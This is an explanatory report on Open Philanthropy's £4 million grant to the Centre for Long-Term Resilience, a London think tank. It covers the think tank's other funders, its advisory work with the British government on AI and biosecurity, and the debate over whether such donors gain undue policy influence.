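# Open Philanthropy's funding of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

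## The grant and CLTR's other funders

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that advises the British government on artificial intelligence, biosecurity and risk management. In August 2024 it received a £4 million grant from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which also promised to match up to £3 million from other donors. CLTR was by then established in British AI policy and had been active around the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The grant is part of a wider dispute over whether large donors gain undue influence through the think tanks they fund. That dispute depends largely on the size and timing of the grant and on who else was funding CLTR.

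### CLTR and Open Philanthropy

Angus Mercer founded CLTR and has been a director since the company was formed on 11 November 2019, according to Companies House's *ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED*. CLTR's registered name is Alpenglow Group Limited, and several early donors list it under that name. It is a non-profit company limited by guarantee, so it has no shares. Niel Bowerman, who worked on AI policy, and the researchers Jade Leung and Cassidy Nelson joined Mercer on the board in early 2020. All three had left by February 2024, six months before the grant.

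CLTR is not a registered charity, so its donors cannot use Gift Aid, the British tax relief on charitable gifts. Its status also affects what outsiders can learn about its finances. The Charity Commission publishes the yearly income of registered charities, while a small company may file accounts that omit turnover.

The EA Forum (2023), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes three areas of CLTR's work. The first is AI, including systems that behave in unintended ways in high-stakes settings. The second is biosecurity, which covers natural outbreaks, laboratory leaks, bioweapons and research that could be used for good or harm. The third is risk management, which covers how governments identify, assess and reduce extreme risks, CLTR's term for high-impact threats with global reach. CLTR writes policy recommendations, tests draft decisions for weaknesses, holds workshops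 and helps place outside experts in government.

CLTR's staff nearly doubled in the year of the grant. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a digest of the company's filings, lists 15 employees for the year to 30 November 2024, up from 8 the year before. British accounts normally report average headcount over the year, so much of the hiring probably came before CLTR announced the grant that October.

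Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It grew out of a partnership between the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became a separate organisation in 2017. Its staff investigate and choose grant recipients, but other bodies, chiefly Good Ventures, hold the money and pay it out, so Open Philanthropy says that it "recommends" grants. Good Ventures therefore publishes the text of the CLTR grant on its own site, under the title *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

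Open Philanthropy and most of CLTR's named donors are part of the effective altruism movement or close to it. The movement, which took shape in Oxford around 2010, tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its followers compare causes by the scale of the problem, how much extra money can achieve, and how little others already spend. This reasoning gives great weight to unlikely disasters with very high death tolls. If a catastrophe would kill billions of people, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves millions of lives on average. Many of the movement's donors therefore prioritize engineered pandemics and advanced AI, which are also CLTR's main subjects.

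### The terms of the award

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £4,000,000 ($5,119,246 at the time of conversion) over three years, according to its four-sentence public text on the award, *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024). It also promised to match CLTR's fundraising pound for pound, up to a further £3,000,000 (about $4.0 million). CLTR announced the grant and the match on 10 October 2024, giving the same sterling figures. Its notice survives in Longterm Wiki's *New grant announcement and match fund now live*.

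The £4 million is general support for CLTR's work as a whole rather than a named project, so CLTR can spend it on salaries, rent or any of its three areas. Open Philanthropy files the grant under both potential risks from advanced AI and biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, although the entry in its grants database carries only the biosecurity label. The published terms give no split between the two, so it is unclear how much of the money pays for work on AI.

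The £4 million base grant averages £1.33 million a year, or about £89,000 for each of the 15 people CLTR employed in 2024. Open Philanthropy also matches gifts from other donors, up to £3 million. If they give the full £3 million, CLTR receives £10 million in total, of which £7 million (70%) comes from Open Philanthropy.

| Other donors give | Open Philanthropy adds | Total package | Open Philanthropy's share |
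|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £0 | £4 million | 100% |
| £1 million | £1 million | £6 million | 83% |
| £2 million | £2 million | £8 million | 75% |
| £3 million | £3 million | £10 million | 70% |

The last column gives shares of the package, not of CLTR's whole income. CLTR already had money in the bank and can keep raising more after the match reaches its limit. For example, another £4 million from elsewhere over the same three years would reduce Open Philanthropy's share to half.

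Whether the match reduces CLTR's reliance on Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, depends on what other donors would have given without it. Under the match, Open Philanthropy's share falls with every pound that others give. But if they would have given £3 million anyway, Open Philanthropy would have supplied £4 million out of £7 million, or 57%, without the match, so the match has raised its share to 70%. If they would have given nothing, the match has lowered the share from 100% to 70%. The share is the same with or without the match if others would have given about £1.7 million regardless, because £4 million is 70% of £5.7 million.

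CLTR gains money in either case, and a campaign may bring in donors who keep giving afterwards. But until the match reaches its limit, losing a £1 gift costs CLTR £2. The published terms also allow CLTR's dependence on Open Philanthropy to rise, because Open Philanthropy agreed to match money from "other donors" without requiring that they be new or that existing donors give more than before.

### Who else paid

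CLTR's largest named early funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaking programme funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In each round, a small panel estimates how much good more money would do at each applicant. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each panellist's estimates, and an app combines them into proposed sums, which he can adjust.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) recommends $1,013,000 for Alpenglow, the third-largest award on the list. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) recommends a second award of $885,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) reported a third, of $908,000, in the next round, where only the AI safety group Redwood Research received more. These are recommended sums, and SFF warns that practical difficulties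 can stop a grant from going through, but their total of $2,806,000 fits the EA Forum's statement that CLTR had received over $2.8 million by June 2022.

All three awards were for general support and went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that received the money on CLTR's behalf. Tallinn's support continued after Open Philanthropy's grant. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $1,083,000 for CLTR, this time through Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving and had recommended CLTR to donors in August 2023. Under the rule that SFF set out in 2022, this total includes the $110,000 advance shown in brackets beside it.

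The other named donors gave less. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pools gifts for effective altruism projects, gave $100,000 in May 2021, and the Powoki Foundation gave the same amount. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit that Tallinn co-founded, gave $769,000, according to its *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* (2023). The Emerging Challenges Fund, run by the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, gave $150,000 in 2024 for advice on biosecurity and AI policy. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, gave $400,000 in 2025.

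| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,013,000 |
| May 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 |
| Second half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $885,000 |
| First half of 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $908,000 |
| Before August 2024 | Unnamed private foundation | Over £1 million |
| Before August 2024 | Powoki Foundation | $100,000 |
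| December 2023 (date published) | Future of Life Institute | $769,000 |
| 2024 | Emerging Challenges Fund | $150,000 |
| August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | £4,000,000, plus a match of up to £3,000,000 |
| Second half of 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,083,000 |
| 2025 | Sentinel Bio | $400,000 |

The awards before August 2024 total about $3.8 million plus the foundation's £1 million or more, excluding the Emerging Challenges Fund's gift, which may have come later in the year. Together they come to roughly $5 million, close to the value of Open Philanthropy's base grant alone. The list may be incomplete, since donors do not have to publish their gifts. SFF supplied about three quarters of the $3.8 million, which indicates that CLTR relied heavily on one wealthy person before Open Philanthropy arrived. The unnamed foundation was the second-largest source, and outsiders cannot tell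 whether it was independent of the others without knowing its name.

The public record shows one direct grant from Open Philanthropy to CLTR, made in August 2024, nine months after the AI Safety Summit. Smaller sums could have reached CLTR earlier through the EA Infrastructure Fund, which gave it $100,000 in May 2021. The fund pools its donors' money, so that grant cannot be traced to any one donor, and Open Philanthropy may or may not have been among the sources. Even if Open Philanthropy had supplied all of it, the amount would equal only 2% of the 2024 grant. Tallinn gave $699,000 to the same fund in the second half of 2021, too late to have paid for the May grant.

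### Income and disclosure

CLTR's accounts for the year to 30 November 2024 do not state its turnover, so they do not show what share of its income comes from Open Philanthropy. According to Endole, CLTR held £3.84 million in cash at the end of that year, £1.08 million more than a year earlier. It therefore had about £2.76 million at the end of November 2023, before Open Philanthropy made its award. That is as much as two years of the base grant, so CLTR was not struggling financially at the time.

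The same accounts show net assets of only £272, with liabilities almost equal to the total assets of £3.93 million. This is probably no cause for alarm, because non-profits commonly record grants they have received but not yet spent as liabilities. A think tank that had received several years' funding in advance would show a similar balance.

The named gifts give a rough estimate of how much CLTR depends on Open Philanthropy. The base grant is worth £1.33 million a year, SFF's 2024 award was worth about £850,000, and the Emerging Challenges Fund gave about £120,000. If these were CLTR's only income in a year, Open Philanthropy would supply about 58% of the total. Gifts from unnamed donors would lower that share, and match payments would raise it.

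The Centre for Long-Term Resilience describes itself on its website as strictly independent and non-partisan. It says donors have no influence over the outcomes of its work and must accept this in writing before they give. It refers readers to its annual reports, including its *Annual Report 2022*, for details of its activities and funders.

Open Philanthropy has not published a detailed rationale for the grant. Its four sentences about the grant give the sums, briefly describe CLTR and name the two focus areas, but do not explain what in CLTR's record persuaded the staff or what results they expected. In its announcement, CLTR gives its own reason, a "crucial window of opportunity" to shape the course of AI and biosecurity. Neither organisation has disclosed how much of the match CLTR used.

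The grant's three years end in 2027, and neither Open Philanthropy nor CLTR has said whether support will continue. CLTR would need more than one and a half times the amount of SFF's 2024 grant every year to replace the base grant alone.

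## CLTR's work with the British government

CLTR seeks influence mainly by doing policy work for officials who lack the time or expertise to do it themselves. On its *About* page, CLTR calls this giving government "extra hands". Its leaders already knew how ministries work. Angus Mercer had been a policy adviser in the international development secretary's office, and CLTR's director, Sophie Dannreuther, had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. Most of CLTR's documented contact with officials came before Open Philanthropy's August 2024 grant.

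### Proposals and evidence, 2021 and 2022

CLTR made its name with *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), which made 19 recommendations that CLTR wanted the government to carry out within a year. The first author, Toby Ord, is an Oxford philosopher known for *The Precipice*, a book on threats to human survival. *Future Proof* argued that Covid-19 had created public support for disaster planning that would soon fade. It focused on AI and biosecurity because Ord and his co-authors thought policymakers neglected both compared with climate change and nuclear weapons.

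They put a price on ten of the proposals, totalling about £53 million a year plus a one-off prize of £3 million. The most expensive, at £35 million a year, was free computing power for AI safety research and other socially useful work. Two cheaper proposals would have paid for a unit to track AI progress and a fellowship to bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service. They also asked the government to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, to screen all orders for synthetic DNA, and to appoint a Chief Risk Officer.

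The report carried endorsements from the former defence secretary Des Browne, the former cabinet minister Oliver Letwin and the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended it to leaders around the world. A week after the launch, the investor Matt Clifford interviewed Mercer, Dannreuther and the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis for a podcast episode also called *Future Proof*. Two years later, Clifford became one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the AI Safety Summit. The interview shows that he knew CLTR's ideas by then, but not that he acted on them.

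In 2022 CLTR moved from one broad report to separate papers for particular officials and inquiries. It sent evidence to the government's review of computing capacity in August, and on 22 September it published proposals on AI, biosecurity and risk management, according to CLTR's *Our Work*. In November it gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which was examining how Britain should govern AI. Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, co-wrote the submission.

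The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* summary recommends having expert bodies that could find gaps between existing regulators, working more with other countries on shared risks, and considering rules that would apply across sectors and anticipate extreme risks. The government did not follow the last recommendation at first. Its March 2023 white paper relied on broad principles for existing regulators to apply, without new legislation. In February 2024 ministers accepted that the most capable models would eventually need binding rules, but did not introduce any.

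### Claimed effects on government policy

CLTR and its supporters say it helped shape the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, the 2023 Biological Security Strategy and the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's confidential ranking of threats to the country. Later policy resembles several proposals in *Future Proof*, although usually in a weaker form.

| Proposal in *Future Proof*, June 2021 | Later government policy | Match |
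|---|---|---|
| Keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications | Defence AI Strategy, June 2022: humans keep political control of nuclear weapons, whatever use the military makes of AI | Partial |
| Set up a Biosecurity Leadership Council | Biological Security Strategy, June 2023: a council of the same name | Close |
| Make one body responsible for all biological threats | Same strategy: a lead minister and a taskforce to coordinate departments | Partial |
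| Screen all DNA synthesis for dangerous pathogens | Voluntary screening guidance, October 2024 | Partial |
| Improve how the NSRA covers extreme risks | A longer time horizon for accidents and natural hazards, in use by 2023 | Partial |
| Appoint a Chief Risk Officer | Resilience Framework, December 2022: a Head of Resilience | Partial |

The defence strategy offers limited support for the claim. *Future Proof* asked for a ban on AI in nuclear command systems, whereas the ministry promised human control "regardless of any use of AI" in them. That wording permits uses of AI that the proposed ban would have ruled out. The ministry did urge other nuclear states to make the same promise, which is close to the international leadership proposed in *Future Proof*.

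The evidence is better on biosecurity, because the government used the same name for its new council. But the name was not distinctive, because Ord and colleagues had pointed to the existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council as a model. CLTR may have affected the form of the strategy, but it did not start the reform, which was under way before their report appeared. A parliamentary committee had called for a national biosecurity centre in December 2020, and in March 2021 the government said it was working out who should be responsible for biosecurity in the long term.

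In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021), a House of Lords committee also criticised the NSRA's two-year horizon and called for a Chief Risk Officer. The government had also asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the assessment's method. By 2023 the government was assessing accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two. This change is consistent with advice from CLTR, the committee and the Academy, so it is weak evidence that any one of them influenced the government.

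CLTR had more direct contact with a related project, the government's assessment of chronic risks, which build up over years. The UK government's *Resilience to long-term trends and transitions to 2050* explains that the government decided to assess these risks separately from sudden emergencies. Between March and May 2024, before Open Philanthropy's grant, CLTR sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of these risks. The government published its Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025, almost a year after the grant.

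### The Frontier AI Taskforce

In 2023 the government began building a team of AI researchers. It announced a taskforce in April, appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it in June, and named it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. The team's job was to test the most capable models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister and the department's secretary of state. In November 2023 the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

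CLTR had no documented formal role in the Taskforce. In its first progress report, on 7 September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) listed seven members of its advisory board, none of whom worked for CLTR: the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, three national security officials, the doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, and Clifford. The only secondees in the report were Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how the public can help govern technology.

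CLTR is also not among the 11 partners that the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named on 30 October: ARC Evals, Advai, the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, RAND, Redwood Research, Trail of Bits, Apollo Research and OpenMined. Its absence is not surprising, because most of these organisations test AI models, build software or study technical risks, while CLTR mainly writes policy. The two reports name only some of the staff, so a short or unannounced placement is still possible. The EA Forum does not name anyone CLTR has helped place in government.

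Jade Leung, who had contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof* while on CLTR's board, joined the Taskforce in October 2023. She came from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of advanced AI. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, announced her appointment as chief technology officer. CLTR therefore had a contact inside the government's main AI safety body, though she was not there as its representative.

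The Taskforce also brought technical AI experts into government, which was part of what *Future Proof* had recommended. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. By the end of October, the research team had a combined 150 years of such experience. But the government hired these people directly instead of using the fellowship CLTR had proposed. It had not acted on the idea at this scale in the two years after CLTR published it, and did so after ChatGPT had made AI a priority for ministers.

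### The AI Safety Summit

The government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ministers wanted countries and companies to agree on the risks of frontier AI and what to do about them. CLTR tried to influence the preparations, and Whittlestone set out its aims in August in *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*. She wanted companies to make commitments that outsiders could check, and governments to require AI developers to report on their work. She also worried that the event would centre on chief executives and national leaders, and asked for a larger role for independent experts.

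CLTR pursued these aims through direct contact with civil servants. Whittlestone wrote that it was talking to several DSIT teams and discussing reporting rules with policymakers. It was also holding workshops on the governance of large AI models with RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Office for AI, the government unit then responsible for AI policy. Her account is the best evidence of CLTR's part in the summit. It shows that officials were working with CLTR before the event, but it comes from CLTR itself, and Whittlestone did not say which suggestions the officials accepted.

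The same month, CLTR and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a guide for policymakers. The guide divides AI risks into those that arise when developers build a system, when people first use it, and as it spreads through society. It recommends that the government collect reports of AI incidents, consider licensing developers, and keep autonomous AI agents out of functions such as power supply and nuclear deterrence. The Turing Institute's defence and security programme supported the research.

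On 18 October Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose of CLTR published a paper on AI and biological weapons. The Taskforce had named biosecurity as a concern six weeks earlier, so the paper did not put the subject on the agenda. CLTR published two more papers before the grant, one on the practical problems of screening DNA orders and one on how the government should assess AI tools built for biology. It favoured broad risk assessments of those tools over tests of the models alone.

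The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance lists CLTR and Open Philanthropy among the 46 academic and civil society bodies that attended. The others include the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, which are best known for work on the present harms of AI, and the Future of Life Institute, another of CLTR's donors. Attendance does not show that CLTR helped to plan the summit, and Open Philanthropy's grant came nine months later.

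The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of pre-summit engagement does not name CLTR as a partner. According to the summary, officials planned 24 events and worked with six partners: two national academies (the Royal Society and the British Academy), the trade body techUK, the entrepreneurs' network Founders Forum, the British Standards Institution and the Alan Turing Institute. They also held a roundtable for think tanks, which CLTR may have attended, but did not publish the names of those present. The summary does not attribute opinions to particular participants, so it does not show whose advice officials used.

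CLTR also had no named role in *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the scientific paper that the government prepared for the summit. The paper thanks eight expert reviewers, none of them from CLTR. One reviewer, Alexander Babuta, directed the Turing Institute centre that had published the August guide with CLTR.

The summit only partly met CLTR's aims. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for greater transparency from AI developers but did not require them to report anything. Several companies published their safety policies and agreed to work with governments on testing, also voluntarily. Whittlestone had wanted the summit to go further, and told TIME beforehand that Britain should move beyond "pinky promises" from companies.

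Although she had mostly worked on extreme risks, she also said she almost worried that the government's attention to them had "gone too far", at the expense of problems such as inequality and the concentration of power. She had encouraged officials to involve experts in AI ethics, and some were on the final attendee list, but many other people had asked for the same thing.

### Advice before and after the grant

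CLTR continued to work with the government in the months before Open Philanthropy's award. CLTR says it wrote a brief for DSIT in the spring of 2024 on how developers of frontier AI should manage risk. The brief covered both future regulation and the companies' own practice. CLTR also gave written evidence to the Commons Public Accounts Committee on the government's use of AI, and oral evidence to a House of Lords committee on engineering biology.

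CLTR also met ministers. Before the second AI summit, which Britain and South Korea held in Seoul in May 2024, it joined a roundtable with the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the junior minister Saqib Bhatti. It also commented on the interim version of the international scientific report that Bengio led. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) participant list includes only nine academic and civil society bodies, six of which had been at Bletchley Park. Neither CLTR nor Open Philanthropy is among the nine, but CLTR's absence from this smaller meeting did not mean it had lost access to ministers.

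CLTR also prepared for a change of government by briefing Labour representatives on a "three lines" system for managing national risks. In such a system, each department usually manages its own risks, a central team sets standards and challenges the departments, and independent auditors check both. *Future Proof* had proposed the same system three years earlier. Labour won the general election in July 2024, a month before the grant.

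The work on AI incidents also began before August 2024. In June CLTR proposed that the government collect reports of AI failures and misuse, as aviation authorities do for accidents and near misses. It wanted DSIT to develop the ability to monitor and respond to such incidents, possibly starting with a trial database. It reasoned that each regulator sees only its own sector and could miss a fault that appears in several.

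After the grant, CLTR continued along the same lines, working on preparedness for AI security incidents and doing further research on biology. In 2025 it published the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* with RAND Europe, to help governments decide which tools need the most attention. The grant is for general support, so its terms do not show which later projects it paid for. CLTR was already advising on its main subjects before Open Philanthropy's award, so the money does not explain why it chose them, though it may have allowed CLTR to do more.

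### Why its influence is hard to measure

Most accounts of CLTR's success come from CLTR, its donors or people who work with it. They may be accurate, since CLTR knows more than outsiders about its private meetings. But a think tank has reason to emphasise proposals the government adopted over those it ignored, especially when raising money. Some of the outside praise is not independent either. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk paper that Mercer and Ord co-wrote, recommends *Future Proof* as a source of "costed, actionable recommendations".

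Officials also heard similar advice from people who moved between the same few organisations. Whittlestone contributed to *Future Proof* while at Cambridge and later joined CLTR. She is also an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone*, and that centre separately attended the Bletchley summit. The Lords committee that criticised the NSRA included Rees and Browne, who had both endorsed *Future Proof*. The committee may have spread CLTR's ideas, or its members may already have held the same views. Rees helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk years before CLTR existed.

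Britain's investment in computing power shows how hard it is to identify CLTR's influence. CLTR's authors asked for free computing power in 2021, and CLTR gave evidence to the government's computing review in 2022. The review recommended a national AI Research Resource in March 2023, and by October the Taskforce was helping DSIT and the University of Bristol set it up. Each step is consistent with CLTR's influence, but universities and AI researchers had also asked for more computing power, and the resource serves many kinds of research besides AI safety.

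An organisation's influence is easier to show when it proposes something unusual and officials adopt the details. The Biosecurity Leadership Council is the closest case in CLTR's record, because the government's council has the same name as the one CLTR proposed. CLTR may also have changed policy without leaving a public trace, for instance by persuading officials to drop a bad idea from a draft. A better test would be possible if CLTR or the Cabinet Office released the six commentaries on chronic risks alongside the drafts, because readers could then see which passages officials changed after receiving CLTR's comments.

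## The dispute over funder influence

Critics of Open Philanthropy and similar donors mainly complain that a few people with shared beliefs pay for much of the expert advice on catastrophic AI risk. They say that governments therefore hear one view from many apparently separate bodies, and that harms AI already causes get less attention. The critics' main texts do not mention CLTR. There seems to be little published criticism of CLTR's funding, and little defence of it apart from CLTR's own statements.

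### The critics' case

If five organisations give a minister the same answer about catastrophic AI risk, their agreement is much weaker evidence when the same two or three donors fund all five and chose them for their views. This is true even if all five answer honestly. CLTR, for example, attended the AI Safety Summit alongside one existing donor, the Future of Life Institute, and one future donor, Open Philanthropy.

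The Citizens, a non-profit that works on democracy and data rights, made a version of this argument about the Frontier AI Taskforce in October 2023, examining four people. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Paul Christiano was an OpenAI employee and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and he lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director. David Krueger, a researcher on the Taskforce, had received money from CLTR's two largest named donors, with $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy and $880,000 from SFF. The complaints about Matt Clifford and Yoshua Bengio mainly concerned technology companies. DeepMind's founders had invested in Clifford's firm, and Google had given about $10 million to Bengio's research institute.

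These links do not show that anyone changed the Taskforce's work to please a donor. The Citizens also left out the other four members of the advisory board, three of whom were national security officials who probably would have been interested in dangerous technology without a philanthropist's influence. Its report does not mention CLTR, so it supports a charge about the network but not about this grant, which came ten months later.

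Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals made a broader complaint in an open letter to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, according to the news site NEN, which printed the text. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. They wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", such as people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled by one for a loan. They blamed the companies that build frontier systems and named no philanthropic donor.

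In Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit*, Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said AI companies would rather discuss theoretical future harms than current ones. The article, which drew on enquiries by The Citizens, also criticised the government for not explaining why it chose biosecurity as a focus. Biosecurity is one of CLTR's main subjects, but the article was about companies, not think tanks or their donors.

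In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a later paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain in more detail why concern about extinction might crowd out everything else. They object to how effective altruists weigh unlikely disasters. If the calculation includes a nearly endless number of future people, they argue, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present harm. They call this false precision because the 1% comes from experts' guesses, not repeated observation. They also think such calculations neglect another route to catastrophe, in which human rights abuses weaken democracy, governments stop cooperating, and nobody can then deal with existential threats.

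Loi and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute as influential organisations in AI policy. Their main example is an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed Max Katz with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The example shows that Open Philanthropy's funding put someone close to an important politician, but not what Katz advised or whether Heinrich followed his advice.

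They also argue that a focus on remote risks suits AI companies because it does not threaten their current business. This argument fits CLTR poorly, because before the grant CLTR wanted the government to consider licensing AI developers and to make them report on their work. Either measure would have constrained companies in the near term.

The attack from the American right came in November 2025, when David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted FTX founder Sam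 Bankman-Fried. She calls Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. Moskovitz and Tallinn are also the main sources of CLTR's known funding.

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the gap does not show that donors caused American distrust. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not what the billionaires talk about.

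Open Philanthropy replied that AI has "enormous potential" as well as "unprecedented risks", and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them. This answers the claim that it is hostile to technology, but not the claim that too much of the field depends on Open Philanthropy.

Sacks and AlgorithmWatch agree that these donors have too much influence, but disagree about its effect. Sacks thinks their money has made Americans too afraid of AI, while AlgorithmWatch thinks the focus on remote disasters lets companies avoid accountability. Evidence for one complaint therefore doesn't necessarily support the other.

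### The defenders' case

Open Philanthropy gave CLTR general support, so CLTR chooses its own projects and staff. A donor that wanted particular conclusions could have paid for particular reports instead. *Future Proof* shows that CLTR's leaders held their views long before the grant. Donors tend to look for groups they agree with, which could explain why Open Philanthropy and CLTR have similar beliefs, even if neither pressured the other.

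The Centre for Long-Term Resilience calls itself "independent and non-partisan" and says it offers the government "genuinely impartial thinking". It used the same wording on its website in April 2024, before the grant. It says its ideas come from private-sector risk management, research on existential risk, concern for social justice and "some of the ideas of effective altruism".

There is good evidence that CLTR is "non-partisan", since it briefed Labour before the 2024 election while also advising Conservative ministers. "Impartial" is harder to accept without qualification because, although CLTR may weigh the evidence fairly within its field, specialising in extreme risks already involves a judgement about which problems matter most.

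Defenders can also ask who else would pay for this work. AI companies can afford their own policy staff, so ministers might hear more from them if independent groups refused philanthropists' money. Small donations are rarely enough. *Following the money* (Wilkins, 2023), a study of British think tank funding, reports that the Scottish think tank Common Weal relies on monthly gifts averaging £10, along with events and merchandise. Common Weal's yearly income was about £145,000, or 11% of the annual value of Open Philanthropy's base grant to CLTR.

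It is also not unusual for a British think tank to depend on one foundation. Wilkins records that Centre for Cities received £1.1 million of its £1.7 million income, about 64%, from the Gatsby Foundation. Open Philanthropy's estimated share of CLTR's income is similar, at 58%. But a donor can still have influence even if the arrangement is common, and a foundation that supports many of the groups advising on AI has more effect on debate in its field than one that supports a single think tank on urban policy.

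### Direction, selection and caution

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "influence" to mean three different things. A donor can direct a grantee's conclusions, for example by asking for changes to a draft. It can also select which views get heard by deciding which groups can afford staff, even if it never contacts them again. Finally, a grantee that wants its funding renewed can avoid work it expects the donor to dislike. This requires no action from the donor, who may not know it is happening.

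No public evidence shows that Open Philanthropy directed CLTR's work. CLTR's written terms for donors do not allow it, and the Open Philanthropy text does not tie the money to any policy position. The signed grant agreement and the correspondence about drafts would show more than either statement.

The most convincing charge is that donors choose groups that already agree with them, and the defenders' own argument partly supports it. Such groups can be completely sincere and still crowd out others. This is not misconduct, because every foundation has to choose whom to support. Whether it distorts British policy depends on how much money goes to groups with other priorities, such as algorithmic discrimination or workers' rights. A list of funding for all the organisations that advised the government on AI between 2021 and 2024 would help show whether it does.

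Anticipatory caution is the hardest form of funder influence to detect, because its effect is mostly that some papers are never written. Former employees could describe which projects CLTR dropped and why, though people who left on bad terms might exaggerate.

The date of the grant, nine months after the summit, answers some versions of the charge better than others.

| Version of the charge | Does the August 2024 date answer it? |
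|---|---|
| The grant paid for CLTR's work around the summit | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy used a direct grant to control what CLTR told officials in 2023 | Yes, unless an earlier grant is missing from the public record |
| CLTR adjusted its work in 2023 or 2024 in the hope of winning the grant | No, because this could happen before any award |
| Like-minded donors helped CLTR become an established adviser | No, because they had paid for it since 2021 |
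| CLTR has become more cautious since the grant | No, because this concerns later work |

### Access before the grant

CLTR had access to government well before Open Philanthropy's grant, and its leaders' careers are one explanation. According to *Angus Mercer*, a profile from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Mercer had been head of external affairs at the international development department and a senior manager at a public affairs consultancy. Someone with that background would know how to approach officials without a donor's help.

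But other donors in the same movement funded CLTR before much of its documented work with government. SFF's first three awards came before CLTR gave evidence to the government's computing review and to a Commons committee in 2022. SFF probably did not help CLTR gain access to government, but its money could pay for the staff who wrote the submissions and went to the meetings.

CLTR's access to officials may also have helped it win the grant, since donors who want to affect policy have good reason to choose a group that officials already consult. The date of CLTR's first approach to Open Philanthropy, its income from each donor since 2019 and DSIT's records of meetings in 2023 would make it clearer whether the access or the funding came first.

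### Room to disagree

CLTR could probably keep operating for a while if a disagreement with Open Philanthropy ended its funding. If each of its 15 employees cost £100,000 a year including overheads, the cash it held in November 2024 would last about two and a half years. But some of that cash may have been grant money meant for later years, possibly including money from Open Philanthropy.

Having several donors protects CLTR less when it disagrees with a basic belief they share. CLTR could oppose Open Philanthropy on a single policy and still hope for support from SFF. If it decided that catastrophic AI risk did not deserve priority, it could lose both funders, along with most of its other named donors.

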